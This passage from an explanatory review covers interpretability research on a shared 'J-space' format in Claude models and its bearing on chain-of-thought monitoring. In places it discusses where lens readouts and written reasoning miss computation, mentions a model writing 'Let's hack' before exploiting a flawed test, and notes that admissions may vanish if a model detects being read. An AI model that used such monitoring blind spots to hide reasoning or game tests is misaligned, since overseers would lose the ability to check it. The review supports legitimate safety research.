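Nanda considers the core claims replicated and thinks the two failures could be due to the team's mistakes or the model's lower ability. The result for two-step facts, discussed earlier, leaves it unclear whether this model uses the intermediate as a reasoning step. Poetry and arithmetic were also among the paper's best examples of unspoken intermediates. The most clearly replicated finding was that the lens can find concepts that are not in the text.

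The team did not list the France test among its replications. Nanda is also less sure about the paper's structural findings, including those about connectivity, than about the existence of some shared format. Nanda found them largely plausible but suspects that some have other explanations or won't hold for other models.

*JLence*, the small reproduction on open models mentioned earlier, successfully repeated the France swap on three models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. On the largest, Gemma-2-9B, the top answers became "Beijing", "Mandarin" and "Asia", with "Asia" at a probability of 96%.

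The project also applied the France-to-China swap to a question about Germany, whose answer shouldn't have changed. Qwen2.5-7B still answered "Berlin", but on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen the probability of "Berlin" fell from 48% to below 1%, and on Gemma-2-9B the answer became "Beijing". In those two models the edit seems to replace something closer to "European country" than to France. Many questions can therefore depend on one direction even if that direction doesn't represent exactly the concept its token names. A test of broadcast needs questions whose answers should stay the same as well as questions whose answers should change.

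When *JLence* repeated the swap from Spanish to French, the smaller Gemma-2-9B named the wrong language and also continued the passage in French. The direction therefore affected more of the model's behaviour than it did in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Small models may use the same directions for nearly everything, while only larger ones develop separate routes for routine tasks. Differences in method could also explain the result, which comes from one hobby project, so the pattern needs testing on several sizes of the same model.

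### Where the likeness to the brain ends

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, specialised systems for vision, language, movement and so on work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes available for speech, reasoning and planning when it enters a small shared workspace that passes it to all these systems. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe a version they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which neurons with long-range connections do the broadcasting. When a stimulus is strong enough to enter the workspace, brain activity rises suddenly and sustains itself, which they call ignition. This starts about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears.

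Anthropic invited the two neuroscientists to comment on the work, which they consider a landmark. They regard the wide connections of lens directions and the flexible use of one representation as real parallels, but point out several differences, some of which affect what "broadcast" can mean in a transformer.

Dehaene and Naccache objected in their first draft that nobody had shown ignition. Gurnee and colleagues then added the experiment with mixtures of two countries. At the most ambiguous mixture, the J-space part of the activation settled on one country or the other from trial to trial instead of staying in between. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this resembles ignition but say that ignition has yet to be fully demonstrated. The rest of the activation also settled on one country, slightly deeper in the model and a little less sharply, so committing to one interpretation is not unique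 to the shared format.

They also think 25 active concepts is a lot compared with the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. Like the list experiments, they suggest that the true number of independent ideas is much smaller. A transformer also has less need to keep an item active, because attention can retrieve it from an earlier position. When a word disappears from the lens readout, the model may therefore still be able to retrieve it.

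The theory predicts that the brain has neurons specialised for broadcasting, but a transformer has no such units. The J-space is a set of directions in the residual stream, encoded in the same numbers as everything else there, so an overseer cannot isolate it by monitoring particular neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also did not show that the computation outside the J-space happens in separate, specialised modules like those the theory describes.

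The largest difference is that the brain's workspace sends information back to the systems that produced it, in loops that can keep a thought going. Within one forward pass, a transformer sends information only to later layers, at the same position or at later ones. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that many layers in sequence might serve some of the functions of a loop, and that writing tokens and reading them back also provides a loop. But if information first appears near the top of the model, few components can read it during that pass, even if it is in the shared format.

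## Computation that bypasses the shared format

Lens directions account for a small share of variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that share doesn't measure how much the model could do without them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* investigates this with two kinds of experiments. Some swap one concept for another and check which tasks are affected. Others remove the strongest contents of the J-space at every position and measure what the model can still do.

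### One passage, several tasks

The Spanish passage described earlier was one of eight, each in a language that the text never named. The researchers also asked about more facts that depend on the language:

| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
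| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (a French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, when the model named the language or answered questions about it, its answers followed the swap on essentially every trial. The swap hardly affected how the model continued the text or detected the inserted sentence, although the name of the language appeared in the readout at similar rates in every task. Someone watching the readout during the continuation might well have concluded that the "Spanish" representation was keeping the text in Spanish, and only an intervention during that same task could have corrected the mistake.

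The result for the inserted sentence is less convincing than the one for continuation. A model could notice the change by comparing neighbouring words, without needing the name of either language. Other J-space contents that the researchers didn't swap, such as "foreign" or "switch", might also have contributed. So the task may still depend on the J-space even though it doesn't depend on the "Spanish" direction.

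It is also unclear which positions the swap changed. The researchers say it covered the question tokens, but also that it overwrote the representation of the surrounding language. If the passage's own positions kept their "Spanish" direction, attention heads could have retrieved it from there to continue the text. The tasks would then differ in which positions the model reads the language from, and both might use the shared format. The line-width experiment avoids this problem because its swap covered every position.

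### Counting without number words

Emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model must judge whether the next word will fit on the current line. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages and let it continue, asked how many characters a line contained, or asked for the first letter of the word for that number. Their swap replaced the lens directions for the numbers in the forties with those for the corresponding numbers in the sixties.

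As described earlier, no numbers appeared in the readout while the model continued the text, and the swap did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the length in one example, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65, close to the 66 that an exact swap would give.

When they asked for the first letter, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model output only "F". The swap changed the output to "S", the first letter of any number in the sixties. The model used the number to work out the letter but never output the number itself, so the lens wasn't simply picking up a number that the model was about to output.

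Grammar gave similar results. The researchers put one of two questions before the same unfinished passage. When asked for the next word, Sonnet 4.5 answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When asked for the next word's part of speech, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage. The model also continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the name of the dialect hardly appeared in the readout unless the researchers asked for it. Each pair of prompts used the same passage, so the question must have determined whether the label entered the J-space.

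The J-space can also hold a label that contradicts the model's other representations. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" became much stronger in the lens. But the output of a probe for genuine Python code hardly changed when the probe's J-space component was removed. Genuine examples of Python and the other properties tested shifted the corresponding probes' outputs by three to six standard deviations. An overseer who sees "python" in the readout therefore can't tell whether the model has recognised Python or is following an instruction to imagine it.

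### How the line counter works

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had already traced how an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, breaks lines. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

A model receives tokens, so it has to add up their lengths to count characters. Attention heads in the first two layers do this together. Each roughly estimates the count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by an average length of about four characters, then corrects the estimate if recent tokens are unusually long or short. Predictions from five heads in the first layer have an *R*² of 0.93 with the true count, where 1 would be perfect. With eleven heads across both layers, this rises to 0.97.

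Their summed outputs place each count at a different point on a curve in the residual stream. The average activations for the 150 possible counts form a twisted line, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. If the model instead used a single direction, with longer vectors for higher counts, either the vectors would be enormous or the counts would be too close together to distinguish.

The curve also helps the model compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, which it represents on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. Certain attention heads, called boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other. In a simplified version with two dimensions, let count *i* be at angle *iθ* and width *k* at angle *kθ*, where *θ* is small. A head that rotates the count by a further *εθ* produces an attention score proportional to

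cos((*k* − *i* − *ε*)*θ*)

The score is highest when *ε* characters remain, so that *k* − *i* = *ε*. For a line of 50 characters and an *ε* of 5, this means that at character 45 the head attends most strongly to the previous line break. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the score would be proportional to *i* × *k*, which keeps rising along the line instead of peaking near the boundary.

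One of these heads gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain, so the model combines several heads with different values of *ε*. About 90% of the way through the layers, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the likely next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A single linear threshold can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

To check that the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the subspace that encodes it at one early layer. Prediction error rose substantially only where the next token was a line break, which is strong evidence of local use because the test covered all the other tokens in the text. Replacing the count with a different one also changed whether the model broke the line. But the texts contained no questions about line length, and some other component might read the same count to answer one.

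Sonnet 4.5's answer of "46" suggests that the model can convert the count into a number word, unless it counts separately when asked. Editing the curved representation of the count and then asking for the line's length would help settle this, but neither study reports doing so. Because the studies examined different models, the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku also may not match what Sonnet 4.5 uses. A follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found that size alone does not determine how well a model breaks lines.

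The line counter starts in the first layers, well before the J-space has readable contents, and finishes close to the output. If Sonnet 4.5 works similarly, its count and the J-space are both present in the residual stream for much of the model's depth. An overseer then couldn't detect the count just by applying the lens at a different layer.

### Removing the strongest contents

For a broader test, the researchers found the ten most active lens directions at each position and removed the activation's projection onto each. They did this at three strengths, each covering a different range of layers. To avoid blocking the model from saying its answer, they left in place the direction for any word that was among the model's ten most likely next tokens in a normal run.

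At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step factual questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Those that did change tended to depend on something the model had inferred from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without that inference, the model's continuation was still fluent but more generic.

The researchers then ran fourteen tasks, using unablated Claude Haiku 4.5 as an example of a smaller model:

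| Result for Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Close to its normal score, even at the heaviest setting | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), picking the odd one out, SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage), judging sentiment, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable) |
| Well below unablated Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, TriviaQA (general knowledge), two-step questions, translating, writing sonnets |
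| Much less damage with written steps than without | GSM8K (school mathematics problems), answered directly or with the steps written out |

According to the researchers, a model can classify text and extract answers from it without the J-space, but struggles to form an abstract description of the context and write from it. A simpler explanation also fits the results. The five tasks on which performance held up let the model choose from a few labels or from material already in the prompt, while the seven on which it dropped mostly require the model to come up with its own words. MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, yet performance held up only on MMLU. The ablation might therefore make it harder for the model to find words, especially since the exemption covers likely next tokens but not words planned for later. Adding answer options to the TriviaQA questions would help distinguish the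 two explanations.

The researchers suggest that writing out steps protects the GSM8K scores because the text stores information that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. If the model writes an intermediate result such as 21, later forward passes can read it from the text. If the model answers directly, it has to keep the 21 in its activations while working out the next step.

This is probably right, but some of the difference between the two scores may come from the exemption, which favours written working. When the model is about to write "21", that token is likely to be among its top ten predictions, so the ablation leaves it in place. When the model answers directly, "21" is unlikely to be a candidate for the next token, so the ablation can remove it.

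A task that survives ablation might also depend on J-space contents that the ablation missed, since the researchers removed ten directions and a typical activation has about 25 active ones. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda suggests that pushing the activation in the opposite direction may be justified, to compensate for the part of a concept that ablation leaves behind.

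In a separate experiment with open-ended writing, ablating more directions or ablating in later layers tended to make the responses incoherent. *J-Space*, the explanatory article that reproduced the lens on Gemma, therefore describes the ablation's selectivity as substantial but not absolute. We don't yet have an experiment that removes the whole shared format and leaves everything else intact.

### Does anything predict which tasks are automatic?

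The researchers call tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic" and propose this as a possible definition of the term. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition. The label would be more informative if we could identify automatic tasks before running the experiment.

Practice seems to explain only some of these results. Language models predict text throughout pretraining, which fits the results for continuing a passage and breaking lines. But models presumably see a lot of translation in training too, and the swap badly impaired translation. It had little effect on checking a passage for an inserted French sentence, even though that is a less common request.

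More specifically, the researchers suggest that a model uses the J-space when it must pass an intermediate result to whichever later computation the context calls for. This fits the line-width experiment, since a question can require the model to do almost anything with the count, while line breaking always uses it in the same way.

It is hard to apply any criterion to a whole task because steps within the task can respond differently to swaps, as they did in the earlier arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Swapping the lens directions for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on Sonnet 4.5's answer, so the researchers conclude that the first addition happens outside the J-space. Later steps did respond. The lens showed "doubled" before the multiplication, and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping the lens direction for the final 7 made the corresponding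 answer much more likely, but not the most likely.

The criterion can account for this result. The first addition can get the 4 and the 17 directly from the prompt, whereas the model has to compute 21 and pass it on. But this explanation came after the result, so a stronger test would use the criterion to predict the outcome for a new set of problems.

Whether a task depends on the J-space can also vary with depth, even for naming a concept, which is one of its clearest uses. In another experiment, a sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. Ablating "France" early in the middle layers had little effect on naming the country described, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. Ablating "France" in later layers made that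 answer less likely in both cases.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose tasks for which the distinction between flexible and automatic computation seemed clear. They have no way to predict whether a given computation will use the J-space, so each behaviour has to be tested. The result may change if further training makes the behaviour routine, which is a particular concern when the behaviour is harmful.

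### Bypassed, or missed by the lens

The swaps between number words may have failed because the model handles small integers outside the shared format, or because it uses a part of the format that the lens doesn't capture.

The arithmetic problem gives some support to the first explanation. Swaps along the lens directions for 21 and 42 worked in the same model, so the lens can find usable directions for some numbers. The failures for 4 and 17 may therefore reflect how the model performs the first addition. The model might also represent numbers it reads differently from numbers it computes, in which case a direction that works for one kind could fail for the other.

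Other results favour the second explanation. The researchers applied the lens to features that an earlier study had found to be involved in addition. One feature responded when either number ended in 80 to 85, and the lens showed that whole range in the direction the feature reads. If components often read numbers in ranges like this, swapping one number's direction for another's would change only part of their input. The researchers also suggest that the model may combine "+ 7" into a single operation, as it does with doubling. No single token means "add seven", so the lens could miss the operation even if many components used it.

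The case for a bypass is stronger for line breaking, because there is direct evidence of a suitable mechanism, at least in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers found the character count without using the lens, and editing it changed the line breaks. A similar approach could settle the question for small integers. One could average the activations for "four" and for "seven" over many texts, then use the difference to replace one number with the other in several kinds of question. If all the answers changed correctly, the model would have a common representation of small numbers that the lens had missed. If each question needed a different edit, separate representations would be more likely.

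## How information spreads across positions in the text

Later layers at the same position can read anything in the residual stream there, but later positions receive only what their attention heads copy from it. Information can therefore be available to every later layer at one position and still not affect what the model writes two sentences later.

### Looking up a name, then fetching one fact

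In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva and colleagues (2023) studied how models recall facts about named things by blocking attention between chosen positions and checking when this disrupted the answer. For the Michael Jordan example from earlier, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a sequence much like the one they found. MLP blocks retrieve information about him at "Jordan", and attention heads at "of" retrieve "basketball" once the model has determined that the answer should be a sport.

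The lookup cannot take the question into account, because the mask hides later words from the "Jordan" position. The vector there is the same whether the sentence continues with "plays the sport of" or "was born in", so the model has to store whatever might be useful. Fetching is much more selective. Geva and colleagues found that the weights of attention heads often link subjects to particular attributes, so a head may pass on a man's sport but not the city. Someone who examined only the last position would find "basketball" and might think the model had recalled nothing else.

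Models store facts stated in the text just as locally. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) used contexts with two pairs, such as two people and the countries they live in. The researchers replaced the activations for one person and one country with those from a different context. When asked about the new person, the model gave the new country, even though that person's name was nowhere in the text. When asked about the original person, whose name was still there, it did little better than guess. The model stored the link between person and country at the name's own token and the one after it.

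### Summaries on punctuation

A full stop means little by itself, which may be why models use its position to store information about the sentence it ends. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reported early evidence of this. The researchers patched activations at punctuation and, separately, at the phrase that expressed a liking or dislike, then compared the effects on the model's answer. When nothing came between the phrase and the question, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrase. With 10 irrelevant tokens in between, the ratio was 0.63, and with 22 it was 1.15. The model therefore seems to rely more on the information stored at the full stops as the phrase gets further away. In a related test on commas, the researchers froze the attention patterns so that attention couldn't shift away from the patched commas.

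*LLM-Microscope* (2025) found a similar pattern in OPT, Phi and Llama models by trying to reconstruct the earlier text from the activation at a single token. Punctuation, prepositions and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns and adjectives gave the worst. This shows that the information is present at those tokens, but not that the model uses it.

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models use the information held at particular tokens by setting the activations there to zero. From layer 7 onwards, GPT-2 could still answer a question when almost nothing but the full stops and question mark remained, and it did very badly when only those were zeroed. The results were much less clear in other models. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was sufficient in the first and last layers but necessary only in the first. In a Gemma model, it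 was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both sufficient and necessary in any layer. Zeroing is a harsh intervention because a vector of zeros is unlike anything a model normally encounters, but it was equally harsh for all three models. Someone monitoring a model therefore can't assume that a rule about punctuation learned on another model will hold.

Some of what appears at punctuation looks more like a step in a procedure than a summary. In Qwen3.6-27B, Nanda's group found Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" far more often on punctuation than on other tokens, and in Wikipedia text they were strongest at paragraph breaks. They also appeared in crossword clues, wordplay and gibberish. After "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, they came first in the lens readout, followed shortly by "song" or "poem". When the group added text that made the genre clear, these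 tokens became much rarer and the genre appeared earlier.

To test whether the model uses these tokens, the group pushed its activations away from their directions. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally explains the pun. After the push, in an example Nanda picked as typical, it listed the health benefits of eggs. Across 50 responses to each of six prompts, the push made the model less likely to recognise puns, rhymes and wordplay. It failed at any single position and worked only when the group applied it across the punctuation and the formatting tokens after it, or, for the poems, at every position. Ablating the directions instead did little. The model may store its conclusion at several positions, so changing one leaves the others intact. Nanda also can't rule out that a strong enough push just damages the model.

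Results from the oracle lens, which produces short phrases instead of single tokens, are another hint that punctuation is special. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens's phrases read like continuations of the text at most positions, but at full stops, line breaks and the tags that close a message, they often read like comments on the situation. One test transcript contained an email announcing that an AI system would soon be wiped. At the email's timestamp, one phrase from the lens was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", while the model's own predicted text was "2 hours ago". The researchers rewarded the oracle only for reconstructing activations and never told it which positions were which, so the difference probably comes from the activations.

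### One fact in two forms

A fact can also change form when the model copies it to a later position. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. At each full stop, they tried to read the trait of every character described so far from the activation in layer 45 of 64.

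An ordinary probe has one direction per trait. Theirs had several complete sets of directions, which they call slots, and a router for each character that decides how much each slot counts. For an activation **h**, the scores for one character's possible traits are

*α*₁*W*₁**h** + *α*₂*W*₂**h** + … + *α*ₖ*W*ₖ**h**

where each *W* is one slot's set of directions. The router computes the weights *α* from the same activation, and they add up to 1.

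The probe was right 29.7% of the time with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. Each prompt has 144 combinations of a full stop and a character already introduced. In 32 of them the character is the one being described, and in 28 it is the one just before. A probe that always got the current character right and otherwise guessed among the 15 traits would score about 27%, or about 46% if it also always got the previous character right. Both figures are close to the measured ones, and the routers did use one slot mainly for the current character and another mainly for the previous one. Characters further back were much harder to read, except for the first, which stayed readable deep into the list.

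The directions in the two slots are almost unrelated (their correlation is 0.11). The traits also relate to one another differently in each slot, so the second set of directions isn't just a rotated version of the first.

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested which copy the model uses, with short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny." In this list, Alice's height is present at Alice's tokens and, in the other form, at Bob's tokens.

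| Question to the model | Changing Alice's tokens | Changing the copy at Bob's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone tall? | Changes the answer | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character called? | Changes the answer | No effect |
| Who came after Alice? | Large effect | Moves the answer towards a different name |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | Unclear, since pushing either way favoured "yes" | Makes "yes" more or less likely, depending on the direction |

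The model therefore uses the copy. In the third test, most of the effect came from the key vectors, which determine whether a position attracts attention, rather than the value vectors, which determine what it passes on. The model seems to attend to the position marked "the previous character is Alice" and retrieve the name there. In the fourth, the effect appeared when the researchers changed the input to the MLP blocks but not when they changed the keys and values, which suggests that the MLP blocks compare the two characters locally. To answer what Alice is like, however, the model uses Alice's own tokens. In further trials, Bogdan and Lindsey steered along the previous-character directions while asking the model to recite the whole list, and it still recited the original list.

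These experiments always left the original in place when they changed the copy. In self-repair, a component may start to matter only after another is removed, and a copy could likewise matter only when the original is gone. Deleting the trait at Alice's tokens while leaving it at Bob's would test this.

The restriction can cause errors when one word carries two facts. "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." puts two facts on the word "food" and two on "drinks". Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance when asked who prepares or consumes which item, and much larger open models often failed too. Most of the models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. A model can score 75% by storing one fact per word and guessing the other, so even a fairly good score doesn't show that it stored both. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late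 2025, did best when two facts shared a word. They may have learned to make fuller use of information about two characters at one position. Or they may put one fact on "food" and the other on the full stop, which would work around the restriction without removing it.

Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel with their own finding that a model can hold the same information inside or outside the J-space but can report it only when it is inside. Neither group describes a test of whether the current-character form is in the J-space and the previous-character form is outside it.

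### Heads that carry the shared format

If many positions are to use one representation, attention heads have to move it without garbling it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that do this for lens directions, using only the weights. Let *M* be the matrix that turns a vector at the position a head reads into what the head adds at the position it writes to. They scored each head in the middle layers in two ways:

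- *Gain* is the average length of *M***v** over the lens directions **v**, divided by the same average for random directions. It is high if the head passes on lens directions strongly.
- *Label preservation* measures whether a word is still the same word afterwards. Take the direction for "France", apply *M*, and rank all the lens directions by how well they match the result. If "France" comes first the head scores 1, if it comes second 1/2, if tenth 1/10. The final score averages this over many words and compares it with the head's score on random directions.

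A head that turned every country into its capital could have a high gain but would do badly on label preservation. A head that copied everything would preserve labels, but equally well for random directions, so it would score zero. The researchers ranked the heads on both measures, gave each head the worse of its two ranks, and called the best 1% *broadcast heads*. Most of these are in the first half of the middle layers.

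They then set the outputs of these heads to zero at every position and compared the lens readouts on ordinary text before and after. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they zeroed the same number of random heads from the same layers. The model's top prediction for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

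Much of the readout therefore doesn't depend on the broadcast heads. The model may recompute the information at each position, or other heads may carry it there. The broadcast heads matter far more when the information has to come from another position. In the experiment that plants a concept in the user's message and asks the model whether it has noticed one, the model reported the concept at a rate of 0.54 normally and 0.09 without the broadcast heads. Removing random heads instead did not lower the rate. The concept is planted in the user's turn and reported in the reply, so this is a very direct test of whether the heads move information between positions. It doesn't measure how many positions receive the information, because a head that carries the concept to one later position would pass as easily as one that carries it to fifty.

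In the paper, lens directions also interact strongly with the weights that determine what a head copies. They interact less strongly with the weights that determine where it attends, though still more than random directions do. The lens is therefore probably better at showing what has moved between positions than why a head picked one position over another. The GPT-2 circuit for Mary and John depended largely on a pointer to the location of a name, which affects where a head attends. The marker "the previous character is Alice" seems to work similarly.

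### The assistant's reactions on the user's text

Training also changes what a model keeps at a given position. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished Claude model with its base model, the version that has only learned to predict text. In one prompt, a user mentions taking Tylenol and says "all my pain is gone". The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, which is a dangerous overdose. They read the lens at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything.

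| Model | 1,000 mg | 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Base | "pain", "now", "feels" | "pain", "now", "feels" |
| Finished | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" |

The base model writes a similar reply, but represents the danger mainly once the assistant's turn begins. Three small sets of prompts gave the same result. In nine prompts, the user mentioned a bereavement in passing, and words like "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher during the user's message in the finished model than in the base model. In ten prompts, the user described a hazard without seeming to notice it, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. In seven prompts, the user told the model to think of something and keep it secret, and the finished model's eventual choice was often near the top of the readout while it was reading the instruction.

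A plausible reason is that a chat model no longer has to predict what the user will say next, which leaves the positions in the user's text free for work on the reply. The researchers chose the reaction words for the bereavement and hazard prompts themselves. They also only read these activations and didn't change them, so we don't know how much the warning in the reply depends on the "dangerous" activation at the word "is". But the planted-concept experiment shows that J-space contents on the user's text can affect what the model says later.

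Positions in the model's own reasoning also differ in how much later text attends to them. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured attention between pairs of sentences in chains of thought. A few sentences, often ones that set out a plan or backtracked, drew attention from many later ones. This comes closer than the work on broadcast heads to counting how many places read the same information, though the unit is a whole sentence and each later sentence could be reading something different from it. When a later sentence attends to an earlier one, it reads the vectors at that sentence's positions, which can hold more information than the words do.

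### Where an observer would have to look

Attention makes each vector available to every later position in the layers above it, so in that sense all information in a transformer is shared across the text. In practice the vectors are specialised, and no single position contains a summary of everything the model has worked out. For example, the facts about Jordan are at "Jordan", Alice's height is usable for most purposes only at Alice's tokens, and the last position has whatever information the model has brought there so far.

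Reading every position is possible, but for a 10,000-token transcript, ten words from each of 25 layers comes to 2.5 million words. Nanda suggests giving the top ten lens words from every layer and position to another language model and asking it what stands out, which seems workable for short transcripts. For long ones, an observer would want a shortlist of positions, and the evidence favours the last token of each name, punctuation, line breaks and, in a chain of thought, the few sentences that later ones repeatedly draw on.

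The Tylenol case shows the risk in any such list, because nobody would shortlist the word "is" in the middle of a sentence. An observer who skipped that word might still have found the assessment, since the oracle lens, applied to Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same prompt, found a phrase about a toxic dose at the first word of the user's next request. One could measure whether assessments usually stay readable for that long by checking how many of the concepts found by reading every position also appear at the shortlisted ones. Until someone does, a shortlist can save effort but can't establish that a concept was absent. Anyone using probes must also choose which positions to read, and then decide how to pool the scores. Models can even compute over filler tokens that no reader would think to inspect.

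## What chain-of-thought monitoring assumes about hidden computation

Checking a model's activations at every layer and position takes special tools and a lot of computing power. Its chain of thought is ordinary text, which a person or another language model can simply read. The main argument for treating that text as a safeguard comes from Korbak and colleagues:

1. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence during one forward pass.
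2. The most harmful tasks need longer sequences than that.
3. The intermediate results of those tasks must therefore pass through written tokens.
4. People can understand those tokens.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it implies only that some of the reasoning behind a difficult task will appear in the text, and the incriminating part may be missing. A model could write out the technical steps of an attack, which might look like routine engineering, and never mention why it is taking them.

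Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to think out loud (*necessity*) from its tendency to do so (*propensity*). Only necessity supports the claim that a harmful plan would have to appear in the written reasoning. A model that writes "Let's hack" before exploiting a flawed test may not have needed to write anything. Such admissions help a monitor, but they could disappear if training penalises long reasoning or if the model can tell that someone is reading.

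### What the shared format changes

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda calls the shared format a working memory for intermediate results within a forward pass. Korbak and colleagues use the same term for the chain of thought, which carries results from one pass to the next. A model can put much of what is in the shared format into words, but it doesn't have to. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used "spider" as an intermediate result when working out a number of legs, but wrote only the number. The argument for monitoring the chain of thought therefore covers only reasoning too long for one pass, however widely the model broadcasts its intermediate results.

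Broadcast may reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning. If only one component could read each intermediate result, the model could chain steps within a pass only along routes that training had built for that exact combination of steps. With a shared format, a component that doubles numbers can double 21 wherever the 21 came from. A model with a better shared format might then do more varied reasoning in the same number of layers, though nobody seems to have measured this. Text and the shared format also appear to be partly interchangeable as storage, since removing J-space contents did much less damage to Sonnet 4.5's school mathematics when it wrote out its steps.

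Longer inputs don't raise the limit, because moving information from one position to another uses at least one layer. Extra positions only let the model do more computation in parallel.

### How many steps fit in one pass

Layers are a rough unit, because architectures differ in how much work a layer does. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations instead. It treats the network as a circuit in which each operation takes at most two numbers, and defines *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest path that doesn't cross a point people can interpret, such as a written token. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a circuit can add the numbers in four pairs, then the four sums in two pairs, then the last two sums.

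Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. That circuit is usually impossible to find, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the bounds run from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the text length adds only 20 to the largest model's bound.

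Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, a residual stream of *d* dimensions and a text of *S* tokens:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 dimensions and 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the dimensions raises this to 5,400, while doubling the layers raises it to 10,320. The two papers allow slightly different elementary operations, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Sheffield and colleagues found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and found that depth has grown only slowly in recent years. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth.

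This is only partly reassuring. Depth limits how much a model can do in sequence, but we can't infer from it how many steps of a plan fit, since recalling a single fact may take hundreds of elementary operations. In theory, a little more depth can also let a model handle much longer inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can decide whether two points in a network are connected, for inputs of any length. Going from a thousand tokens to a million would require only about twice the depth. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them.

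Theory partly supports the claim that hard tasks need more than one pass. If widely believed conjectures hold, a computer can solve some problems in reasonable time that no shallow circuit can solve, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that these include some planning problems. These results concern how difficulty grows with problem size, so we can learn only by testing whether a particular model can work out how to break into a particular server in one pass.

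### What models now do without writing

In 2024, the evidence suggested that models could do very little reasoning without writing out the steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o by training them on invented facts, then asking questions that required combining two facts without written steps. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have memorised the combination. They failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other came from ordinary training data.

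Results on real facts have improved since. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses questions such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?" (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. It did better than the newer Opus 4.5, so this ability doesn't improve with every release.

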